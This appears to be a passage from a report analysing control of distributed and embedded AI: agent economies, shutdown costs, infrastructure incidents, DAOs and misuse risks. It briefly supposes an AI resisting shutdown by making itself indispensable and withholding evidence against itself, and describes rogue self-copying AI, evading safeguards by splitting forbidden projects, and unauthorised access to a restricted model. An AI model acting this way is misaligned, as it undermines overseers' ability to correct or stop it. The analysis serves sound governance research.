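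Seven years later, Drexler's predictions have held up only in part. AI has been taking over AI research piece by piece, much as he described. But companies have built most of their services on a few very general models, and they sell agents that take on a wide range of tasks. Drexler granted that people would want AI that plans and acts, but he thought fully general agents would offer "no compelling value".

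He took almost no position on who would be in charge. He wrote that automated AI research is compatible with "both strong and weak centralization", and one of his examples shows why. In a translation system from 2017, one component passed fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which had specialised during training without being told to. The work was divided very finely, but all within a single system that its owner could copy, retrain or switch off.

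Drexler also notes that organisations using limited services might eagerly pursue resources and their own survival, even if none of the services did. His model therefore addresses Voss's worry about a machine mind that refuses a minor role better than it addresses Voss's question about which humans would give the orders.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply Drexler's idea to AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

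In their example, agent A takes on a financial report and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, agent D writes and runs code to look for trends, and A combines the results. None of the four agents in the example could have produced the report alone.

Some expect AI spread through networks and devices to have no single controller mainly because of cost. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Shared protocols let agents find one another and exchange work. General ability might emerge from these agents slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. If agents can buy skills from each other, they might not need a coordinator at all. People could also do narrow jobs for a group of agents that sets the goals.

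A group of AI agents might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking what groups of agents can do that their members can't do alone, and looking for "intelligence cores", their term for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The hypothesis rests partly on weaknesses of individual agents that have since shrunk. In 2025, most models couldn't reliably complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. Today's best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a model that can write the whole financial report relies less on agents B, C and D. The argument from cost has weakened less, since using the most capable model to copy figures out of a filing is still wasteful.

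A patchwork of agents may also have few owners. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents may all be copies of one base model, which would make them less likely to work against each other. But if A, B, C and D all run on the same company's private model, that company can retrain or withdraw all four.

### An economy of AI agents

Control becomes much harder when the agents work for different people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe two personal assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach, and the other about public transport. The assistants negotiate, and the one that gives way receives virtual currency, which it can spend on something its user wants more. If most people used such assistants, their deals would form an economy that moved too fast for people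 to supervise. Perhaps no participant would know the state of the whole economy, because the agents would belong to so many people and organisations.

An economy of this kind might arise by design or by accident. It might be *permeable*, so that events inside it affect the human economy, or largely sealed off. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an accidental, permeable one. They warn of something like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse widely blamed on automated trading programs. A barrier between the agents and the rest of the economy would limit the damage, but no single actor can decide how permeable it will be, because that depends on what everyone does. Each firm gains by connecting its agents to real customers and money, even if all firms would be safer with a barrier.

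This is a better reason than Heylighen's to expect that nobody will be in control. It depends on who owns the agents and what each owner stands to gain, not on where the thinking takes place. It doesn't imply that power would be equal. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people with the best AI could gain a growing advantage. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of virtual currency to bid for shared resources such as compute, though they accept that a cleverer agent would still bid more effectively.

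In *Distributional AGI Safety* they go on to propose four layers of protection for markets of this kind. Each layer would give somebody a power over agents that belong to others:

| Layer | Examples | Who would gain power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market rules | Controlled connections to the outside world, a central directory that ties each agent to a legal owner, automatic pauses in trading | Whoever runs the market could exclude an agent or halt activity |
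| Standards for each agent | Safety certificates, a reliable way to interrupt the agent | Certifiers could refuse entry, and authorised overseers could stop an agent |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of risks, tests by simulated attackers, investigations after failures | Independent overseers could investigate and intervene |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, taxes on excessive concentrations of compute | Governments and insurers could set the conditions for taking part |

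Some of the details come from finance. An agent would have to deposit a bond before accepting a high-stakes task, and would lose the money if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A small tax on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding others with requests. Overseers would keep some of their warning thresholds secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

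Every agent would also leave a tamper-proof record of its decisions, so that auditors could trace a harmful result back through a long chain of agents. This would help with the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that none seems responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a company liable without establishing which employee was at fault.

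Much of what the proposal requires doesn't exist yet, and human checks may fail if agents make more decisions than people can review. The proposal would also centralize some control, making the patchwork more like a single system. It acknowledges that the market needs some central enforcement, which powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. To prevent this, it calls for keeping the governors "accountable and incorruptible", but says little about how to do so.

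The market's central directory would be a weak point, like the shared login service in the earlier example of recovery paths. Anyone who gained control of the directory could shut out their rivals' agents or keep a dangerous agent registered.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Schneider's argument is about what happens to people as well as machines. It has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
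2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in this system by connecting to it, so that they affect it and it affects them.
4. If the first three premises hold, the connected people are part of a global brain.

Schneider concludes that connected people become part of a global brain. Her first premise does not require a superintelligence, because a hyperintelligent system can also be a "savant", which far surpasses people at some things and fails at others. She counts today's chatbots as savants, so she regards this premise as already true. She thinks the third premise is true as well, and it doesn't require brain implants. Social media users qualify as nodes because they supply data to an algorithm that then selects what to show them.

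The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. A global brain in Schneider's sense must be a *complex adaptive system*, like an economy or a flock of birds, whose parts adjust to one another and produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts. She says it is hard to tell whether such a system exists now, partly because governments may run secret systems that draw on the public ones. In January 2025 she expected the premise to become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances.

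An AI spread this way could still have a controller. Under Schneider's definition, a global brain can be "leashed in", meaning an organisation controls it, or autonomous, meaning it makes decisions and pursues goals for itself, perhaps in ways its owners can't understand. A system could also be some of each, if it usually obeyed an organisation but had parts that could act alone. Her main example is an "Alphabet Global Brain" that grows out of Google's search, email, maps and documents. It would presumably start out leashed in, because one company decides how those services fit together.

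Schneider worries that a surveillance state could use a global brain to track everyone's movements, and that knowing they were being tracked would be enough to make people obey. She considers earlier writers on the global brain too utopian, and suspects that George Orwell was closer to the truth than Wells. But she thinks a global brain could also be useful, for example by warning people of natural disasters or helping them study the climate.

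### Systems that nobody oversees

Schneider makes a separate argument, developed with Kyle Kilian, for expecting a system without a controller. She calls it the *megasystem control problem*. Competing organisations build AI services that interact across the internet. Each company tests and corrects its own product, but the services together may do things that none of the tests covered. Schneider compares testing each product separately to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves. Because the services have different owners, she argues, "no single corporation or government" has the capacity or authority to control the whole system.

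This could happen without any AI disobeying its owner. Suppose that on the regional grid from the earlier example, one company's AI forecasts electricity prices, another's decides when to charge electric cars, and a third's manages home batteries. The first AI predicts that power will be cheapest at 2 a.m., so the cars and batteries all start charging then, and the price jumps. The forecasting AI learns from this and predicts 3 a.m. for the following night. The surge then moves to that hour, and none of the three companies can see the whole loop.

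Nobody controls this system, but control is possible. Any of the companies could withdraw its AI, and the grid operator could limit how much charging starts at once. Schneider's claim about capacity and authority is stronger than this example supports. The claim is more plausible if the services are in countries that don't cooperate, or if people depend on them so heavily that stopping one would cause serious harm elsewhere.

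People would have to notice the loop before they could stop it. Schneider warns of a *network identification problem*, in which even specialists can't tell where a system begins and ends. One app can send data to several AI networks that each use it differently, and some participants may be secret. A regulator can hardly order a system shut down without knowing what belongs to it. But this problem weakens Schneider's case, because it is hard to check whether a megasystem exists if nobody can identify one.

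Her evidence that separate services might form alliances is weak. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek and learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. The experiment shows that competition can produce strategies that nobody programmed. But for an autonomous global brain to emerge, rival companies' products would also have to combine into something that pursues its own goals, and the experiment is little evidence that they would. The trading programs of 2010 may have interacted disastrously, but they didn't become an agent.

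A single company could assemble a global brain more easily by owning most of its parts. Schneider describes how commercial incentives already push in this direction. Large technology companies link their own services closely, make competitors' products inconvenient to use alongside them, and become difficult to avoid at work. If that continues, the first global brain is likely to be under one company's control. Voss asks which humans would control it. In that case, it would be the people who control the company and any government able to give them orders.

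## What happens to control when AI is built into infrastructure?

Whether embedding an AI spreads control depends mostly on where the model runs and who can update it. A company that puts AI into a million thermostats, cars or water pumps has three main options. Each device can send its readings to a model in the company's cloud, run its own copy of a model that the maker updates over the internet, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and alter. Someone using the device probably couldn't tell which option the company chose.

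### Three designs

In the table below, the owner is whoever owns the device. That might be a household, or a company with thousands of devices.

| Point of control | Model in one company's cloud | Local model that the maker updates | Local open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The maker keeps the only copies | Every device has a copy, usually locked | Anyone can have a copy |
| Compute | The maker or its cloud host | The owner | The owner |
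| Training and instructions | The maker can change both at any time; the owner gives day-to-day instructions | The maker can change both through updates; the owner gives day-to-day instructions | The maker did the original training, but owners can retrain their own copies |
| Access | The maker can cut off any device | The owner has it, unless the device needs the maker's login | The owner |
| Equipment | The owner, if the device has manual controls | The owner, if the device has manual controls | The owner, if the device has manual controls |
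| Updates and stopping | The maker can change or stop the model for everyone at once | The maker can change or stop the model on every device that is online | Each owner can change or stop only their own copy |

When devices rely on a cloud model, their owners can do little except unplug them, even if the devices are spread across a continent. A local model runs on the owners' hardware, so the device keeps working if the internet fails or the maker goes bankrupt. But the maker can still replace the model overnight, as in the earlier example of thermostats that accept signed updates. Only open weights take away the maker's power over every copy, which also means a government can't have the maker correct a dangerous fault everywhere.

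The type of model alone doesn't determine which column a product belongs in. If a carmaker uses an open-weight model but can replace all the software in its cars remotely, drivers are in the same position as with any other model the maker updates. A hospital that blocks updates to a private local model takes away much of the maker's power but also misses security fixes. Many products combine designs. Apple's phones, for example, run a small model on the device and send harder requests to servers.

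### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The American security company CrowdStrike makes software that watches for signs of attack. The software runs on customers' own machines, but CrowdStrike can send new material to all of them, as in the middle column of the table. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a file describing behaviour to look out for. The file was faulty, but a bug in the program that checks such files let it through. Machines that loaded the file tried to read memory outside the permitted range and crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file 78 minutes after sending it.

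Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those affected belonged to organisations that run critical services. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reveals 8.5M Windows computers were affected by CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that banks, airlines and government services went offline.

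CrowdStrike broke millions of computers with a centrally issued update, but it couldn't repair them remotely. Staff had to apply the workaround by hand on each machine unless they found a way to automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Microsoft, which made the operating system, hadn't sent the update and could only help afterwards. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

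Before the crash, CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run the latest version of its main software or stay one or two versions behind. That choice didn't apply to the faulty file, which belonged to a separate class of updates that CrowdStrike sent out quickly to keep up with attackers. Computers at a hospital that always stayed two versions behind could still have crashed.

CrowdStrike then promised to send these files to a small group of machines first. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that it also began to let customers decide where and when to install them. So a company can give customers back some control over updates without redesigning its whole product. But customers who delay the files get slower protection against new attacks.

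The file wasn't an AI model, and CrowdStrike distinguishes such files from the AI that its software also runs. But a company can send new model weights through the same kind of channel, and a bad model might be harder to notice than a bad file, because devices that received a model with a secret loyalty would keep working. The CrowdStrike file visibly crashed computers, and the company knew the cause within 78 minutes.

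### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, makes its own driving software and runs the fleet that uses it. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

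The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order became public only on 17 November. For six days, most passengers didn't know about the order that Waymo had received from the DMV. Anyone could have seen the video of the patrol cars, though, because a car's mistakes happen in public. An AI that manages a water system or ranks hospital patients could make mistakes for much longer before anyone outside noticed.

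The regulator had an easier job in this case because one company controlled the whole fleet. The DMV changed one permit, and Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways across the country. If thousands of people had owned the cars and retrained the driving models, the DMV would have had to find and persuade each of them. The officer on the freeway could stop the car only by getting in front of it.

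Waymo could stop its cars much more easily than it could fix them. After similar incidents in May, it paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes, and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. In late November it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and it still had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). In Chin and colleagues' terms, Waymo could reliably achieve the goal of keeping driverless cars off freeways, but not the goal of getting them to recognise a closed lane.

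The suspension also caused fairly little disruption. Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and people who wanted to use the freeway could drive or call a taxi. Still, some passengers may have switched to more dangerous cars, since Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes too often for past mileage to show how safe the current cars are.

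### Claude and the Maven system

Maven is an AI system that the data company Palantir built to help the US military find targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

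Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Military officers could reject a target, and their commanders could stop using the system. Anthropic could do neither, and it could learn what had happened only if the military told it.

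None of the three designs in the table quite fits this case. Anthropic had kept Claude's weights private, but it couldn't access the military's copy. A maker can therefore lose most of its control over a private model by letting a customer run it.

Human approval gives real control only if the person has the time and information to say no. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many officers worked at once, so that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful officer might have had no reason to object. The control loop would then have failed at the sensing step, before anybody made a decision. By 26 November the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings.

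Sometimes the government doesn't know whether AI was involved in an infrastructure failure. In November 2026 banking services went down in the United States, the authorities grounded all flights nationwide, and the National Security Agency lost its internal network for classified information. Officials had given no satisfying explanation as of 18 November, according to *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing Trying to Explain Why So Many…* (Tangermann, 2026). *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, telling Fox News "I believe that it's the SI". Federal agencies now use "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI. Mullin was relying on one person's word, according to *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’* (Neal, 2026).

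His belief is poor evidence that AI caused the failures. But the confusion still matters for control, because an official who doesn't know which system failed can't tell which one to correct or disconnect.

### Why decentralised systems become concentrated again

A system can start out with no central controller and acquire one later. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023), Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, argues that decentralised technical standards may be necessary to prevent a few companies from dominating the internet, but they aren't sufficient, because the causes of centralisation are often not technical. For example, anyone can still run an email server, but most people use one of a few large providers because filtering spam and getting other servers to accept their mail is a lot of work.

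Blockchain organisations are a more deliberate attempt to spread control. A *blockchain* is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement without a central authority. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) uses one to run a common project, such as a lending service. Members hold tokens that count as votes, and a program can carry out some decisions automatically, so nobody has to trust a chief executive with the money.

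Few people vote in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), and a few large holders have most of the voting power. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, cites a study of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5% of the vote on a proposal held 76.2% of the voting power between them. Participation averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary corporations. If only 6.3% of votes are cast and there is no minimum turnout, someone with a little over 3% of all the votes can pass a proposal alone.

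Another study, covering 872 DAOs, found that the project's own developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide matters by themselves in only 7.54% of them. Control can also change hands quickly, because people can buy voting tokens. In 2024 an investor known as "Humpy" bought enough votes in the lending service Compound to pass a proposal that would have moved some of its reserves into a vault the investor controlled. The two sides settled before the transfer happened.

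Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Counterweights and Complementarities*. They see blockchain as a counterweight to AI, which tends to concentrate power because it needs so much data and compute. People could pool their data in cooperatives and decide together who may train on it, or rent out spare computing power through an open market. But they concede that using a blockchain doesn't guarantee decentralisation, which also depends on design and governance. As the DAO figures show, a handful of people may decide what goes into a record held on thousands of computers.

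Something similar could easily happen to AI in devices. If every household had a thermostat with an open-weight model, somebody would have to test new versions, fix security holes and diagnose faults. Most households would pay a company to do this, and the company would ask for permission to install updates. If most households chose the same company, it could soon change all of their thermostats at once. They could leave, which is an advantage over a locked product, but the company would control the thermostats until they did.

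### Local models and training across many sites

By 2026, running a capable model without a cloud company had become much more practical. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models that fit on one top-end gaming graphics card were about 6 to 12 months behind the world's strongest models. That estimate relies on benchmarks, which often overstate how well small models do in real use. A gaming card is also far more powerful than the chip in a thermostat, but a factory or hospital can now run a useful model on its own premises.

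If the delay that Davidson and colleagues describe also applied to superintelligence, others might later run an equally capable system on much cheaper equipment than the first one needed. They would still be at a disadvantage, because a company with a large data centre could run millions of copies while a hospital ran one.

Training has also begun to spread out, though less far. The chips that train a large model normally exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In one experiment with eight groups, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model of 10 billion weights on computers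 on three continents.

Those computers belonged to many different contributors, so no data centre owner could have stopped the training alone. But Prime Intellect wrote the software and organised the run. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest such projects used roughly a thousand times less compute than leading models, though they were growing faster. If they caught up, governments would find it harder to control AI by watching for large data centres.

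Large companies also train models across several of their own data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. That spreads out the electricity demand but leaves all the control with one company.

### Is an embedded system harder to stop?

Switching off an embedded AI may be technically easy but still very costly. Suppose the authorities suspect that the AI running a power grid is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that they are right, *H* the harm if they are right and leave it running, and *C* the cost of switching it off. If they want to minimise the expected loss, they should switch it off when

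*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose that in the AI's first year a shutdown would cost $1 billion, and the authorities fear the AI could do $100 billion of harm. They should shut it down if that harm is more than 1% likely. Ten years later, the experienced staff have retired and a shutdown would cost $20 billion, so the authorities should act only if the harm is more than 20% likely. They can still shut the AI down, but they need much stronger evidence to justify it.

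Embedding can also raise *H*, since an AI connected to more equipment can do more damage. If *C* and *H* both doubled, the threshold wouldn't move. But officials may give more weight to *C*, because a blackout from shutting the AI off is certain and voters would know whom to blame, while the harm from leaving it on might never happen. An AI that wanted to keep running could easily exploit this by making itself very useful and avoiding giving anyone strong evidence against it.

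Lowering *C* is therefore one of the most direct ways to keep control. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia and other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance recommends that people stay responsible for safety decisions rather than leave them to large language models. It says operators should be able to bypass a failed AI safely and should keep the skills to work without it. It also recommends that, where possible, plants send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to their systems.

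An AI that only receives data and gives advice has much less power over the plant, and staff who still run the plant themselves can ignore it for a day. But this gives up some of the savings that made the AI attractive, and the guidance isn't binding. A utility that pays for regular drills without AI spends more than one that doesn't, and the drills will look like waste until something goes wrong. Grey and Segerie call it *enfeeblement* when people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

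### Failures that many users share

Organisations that use the same model may all fail together. Suppose 1,000 water utilities each have a control system with a 1% chance of failing in a severe heatwave. If the systems are independent, about 10 will fail, and the chance that more than 30 will is less than one in a million. Neighbouring utilities can send engineers and water to those that fail. Now suppose that all 1,000 use one model with a hidden fault that has a 1% chance of appearing in a heatwave. The average number of failures is still 10, but there is now a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all do.

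The shared model may still be better overall. Its maker can afford more testing than each of 1,000 separate utilities could, and once somebody finds a fault, one update can remove it everywhere. If sharing cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01%, many people would accept it. The utilities could get some of the advantages of both shared and separate systems by keeping a simple backup controller that doesn't use AI, as long as the backup doesn't depend on the same cloud service or login.

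Failures can also spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo had to take cars off the road because they couldn't cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. So cutting power to stop one AI could unintentionally disable other services. Grey and Segerie point out that many parties share responsibility for such cascades, which makes it hard to hold any of them accountable.

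### Shutting down whole networks

In the worst case, an uncontrolled AI has copied itself to machines all over the world, and nobody knows where all the copies are. In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that people may be able to turn off small pieces of a world-sized network of devices, but that "in the main" it will always be on. He was writing about ordinary connected devices.

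In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered three things governments could try: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. He concluded that existing tools might not work and could do enormous collateral damage.

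The internet consists of many thousands of independently run networks, so no single organisation could shut it all down to stop an AI. Even if it were shut down, copies of the AI already running inside a data centre could carry on, while the people trying to stop them would lose their usual means of communication. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy the AI's chips would also destroy much of the electrical equipment that hospitals and water systems need. A second AI built to hunt the first would have to be powerful and hard to remove, so people might be unable to control it either.

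Embedding makes all this worse because the AI and the public would depend on the same equipment. *C* would be close to the collapse of modern life, so a shutdown could make sense only if it was likely to succeed and would prevent something even worse. Measures that keep an AI from spreading are therefore worth far more than plans to stop it afterwards.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if no AI escapes and no shutdown fails. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. The argument about coups assumes that institutions serve people because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues apply this premise to the economy and culture as well as the state.

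People influence the economy through their work and what they buy. If AI does most of the work, wages make up a smaller share of income, and people have less to spend. Companies then have less reason to produce what people want and more reason to produce what other companies' AI systems need.

Culture depends on people to create ideas, choose among them and pass them on. That gives people some protection against harmful ideas, although many survive. If AI writes most of what people read, recommends it to them and keeps them company, ideas could spread because they suit the AI systems or their owners.

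The state would also need people less, for the reasons already given. When something goes wrong in one of these areas, people usually correct it through another, as when voters make the state regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues fear this would stop working if people lost influence in all three at about the same time.

Chin and colleagues quote a description of the result, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This loss of control could be *relative*, so that people live comfortably but decide little, or *absolute*, so that they can't even secure what they need. It could happen without any single decision being a mistake. For example, a ministry that adopts AI to process benefit claims may well serve people better that year.

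Voting in DAOs is a small example of how this might happen. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could solve low turnout by voting on members' behalf according to their stated preferences. Participation might rise to nearly 100%, but members would then have little reason to follow the debates and might not notice if their agents misjudged a new situation. They would have less control over the organisation even though it would look more democratic.

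The main objection is that it is unclear why people would let this happen if their AI systems did what they wanted. Such systems would warn people that they were losing influence and help them find a remedy. People would still own the companies and could still vote to tax them. On this view, gradual disempowerment isn't a separate danger. If the AI systems wouldn't help, they are misaligned, and the problem is the familiar one of whether people can control AI. If they help only a few rich owners, the problem is concentration of power.

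Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that people may see what is happening and still be unable to stop it. A company that keeps its human staff could lose to one that replaces its staff with AI, and a country that limits AI could fall behind a rival. Everyone's AI might give the same accurate warning, but whoever acted on it first would be at a disadvantage. Obedient AI doesn't automatically solve this coordination problem.

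That reply is stronger between countries than within one. A government can bind all the companies in its territory with the same law, as it does with taxes and safety rules, so no company loses by complying. It can't bind a rival state this way. The reply also depends on timing, because voters can demand such a law much more effectively while the state still needs their work and taxes.

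## Which misuse and access risks remain whoever is in control?

Misuse means harm done by people who use an AI system that works as they intend. Aligning an AI with its operator doesn't prevent misuse, because the operator may want to hurt people. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, describes three ways an AI could cause a catastrophe by following orders. Its maker might have built it to do whatever the operator asks. Somebody might have removed the refusals from an open-weight model. Or a user might get past a commercial model's safeguards by splitting a forbidden project into harmless-looking tasks.

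An operator can cause harm without intending to. In another of Borretti's examples, an official laboratory legally studies how a pathogen could become more dangerous, and AI helps it run many experiments at once. Each extra experiment adds a small chance of an accident that starts a pandemic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can also do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, so limiting autonomy would leave much of this risk in place.

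### Five arrangements

The table compares five ways of holding a superintelligent AI, assuming that the AI does what its operators ask.

| Arrangement | Who could misuse it | Who could steal or hijack it | Who has no access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company | Its leaders and staff, or customers who get past the safeguards | Spies, criminals, and staff or contractors who abuse their access | Rivals, people who can't pay, and anyone the company or its government excludes |
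| One state | Its leaders, armed forces and security services | Rival states' spies, and officials who abuse their access | Other countries, and probably most of the state's own citizens |
| An international body | Its officials, or a group of members that dominates it | Spies from members and non-members | Non-members, and members who lose votes on how to use it |
| Many holders of open weights | Anyone with enough compute | Nobody needs to steal the weights, but criminals could hijack somebody's copy | People without enough compute or skill |
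| An embedded network | Whoever can update the AI or give it instructions | Anyone who breaks into the update system, a shared login or a connected device | People without the devices, and people the operator cuts off |

Moving the AI from a company to a state would probably reduce misuse by customers, because there would be fewer of them. But it would give the AI to people who already command police and an army, which makes a seizure of power easier. An international body could stop one government from using the AI against its own citizens or its rivals, but the body might be harder to protect from spies, since every member government would have a reason to place loyal people on its staff.

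Publishing the weights removes the risk of weight theft and makes it much harder for one group to keep the AI to itself, but it also gives access to people whom no company or government would have accepted as users. Access still isn't equal, because running a superintelligence may take far more compute than most people can afford.

If an embedded network relies on one company's cloud, that company's leaders could still misuse the AI, and they could also use it to interfere with water pumps and cars. Embedding also gives intruders more places to break in. Some people would be unable to avoid the AI because it would run their water supply.

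Under all five arrangements, someone with permission to use the AI may still do harm with it, and someone without permission may take over a running copy.

### How the number of holders changes the odds

Suppose each of *n* holders would misuse the AI with probability *p*, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them misuses it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that any one holder misuses the AI, is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 holders misuses it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring the overall chance back down to the 1% of a single holder, *p* would have to fall to about 0.01%.

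Some harms need many holders to cooperate. If a takeover required a majority of the 100 holders, the chance that at least 51 would independently choose to take part is about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁴. The real chance would be higher, because conspirators recruit, bribe and threaten each other.

When safety requires every holder to cooperate, it is harder to achieve with more holders. If a government orders all 100 holders to stop, and each obeys 99% of the time, they all obey in only about 37% of cases (0.99¹⁰⁰). For all of them to obey in 99% of cases, each would have to obey 99.99% of the time.

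The results change again if every holder runs a copy of the same model. Suppose the holders are reliable, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that makes every copy cause harm and ignore orders to stop.

| | One holder | 100 independent holders | 100 copies that share one flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of harm if one failure is enough | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of harm if it takes a majority | 1% | Almost zero | 1% |
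| Chance that every copy stops when ordered | 99% | 37% | 99% |

As with the 1,000 water utilities that shared one model, either every copy fails or none does, so requiring a majority no longer gives any protection. In practice, holders of the same open-weight model would face both problems, because different people would be using identical copies. Attackers would also search harder for a flaw that works on 100 systems than for one that works on a single system, so the 1% might rise.

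These probabilities don't account for how much damage a misuser could do. A single holder might face no one capable of resisting, while one misuser among 100 holders would face 99 others with equally good AI. The expected number of misusers is 1 with 100 holders and 0.01 with a single holder, so the expected harm is equal if a single holder could do 100 times as much damage as one misuser among 100.

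Whether spreading the AI among many holders is safer thus depends on the kind of harm. Fewer holders would be safer if one person with a copy could start a pandemic that the other 99 copies couldn't stop, but more holders would be safer if the main danger is that somebody overpowers everyone else. The same superintelligence could probably cause both kinds of harm.

### Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview

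In a recent example, one company decided who may use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes the model as able to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

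Anthropic limited access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. All eleven launch partners are American, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, are major suppliers to Anthropic. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join, including power, water and healthcare organisations. By then, the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

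So a private company was deciding which organisations could protect themselves first. That may well have been better than letting everybody, including criminals, start at the same time. But a hospital or government that wasn't chosen had to rely on its software suppliers having been chosen.

Outsiders got around the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group guessed the model's web address and reached it through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026) relays a report that one member worked for the contractor and that the group kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems. The group was able to use the model without stealing its weights.

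### From restricted to general release

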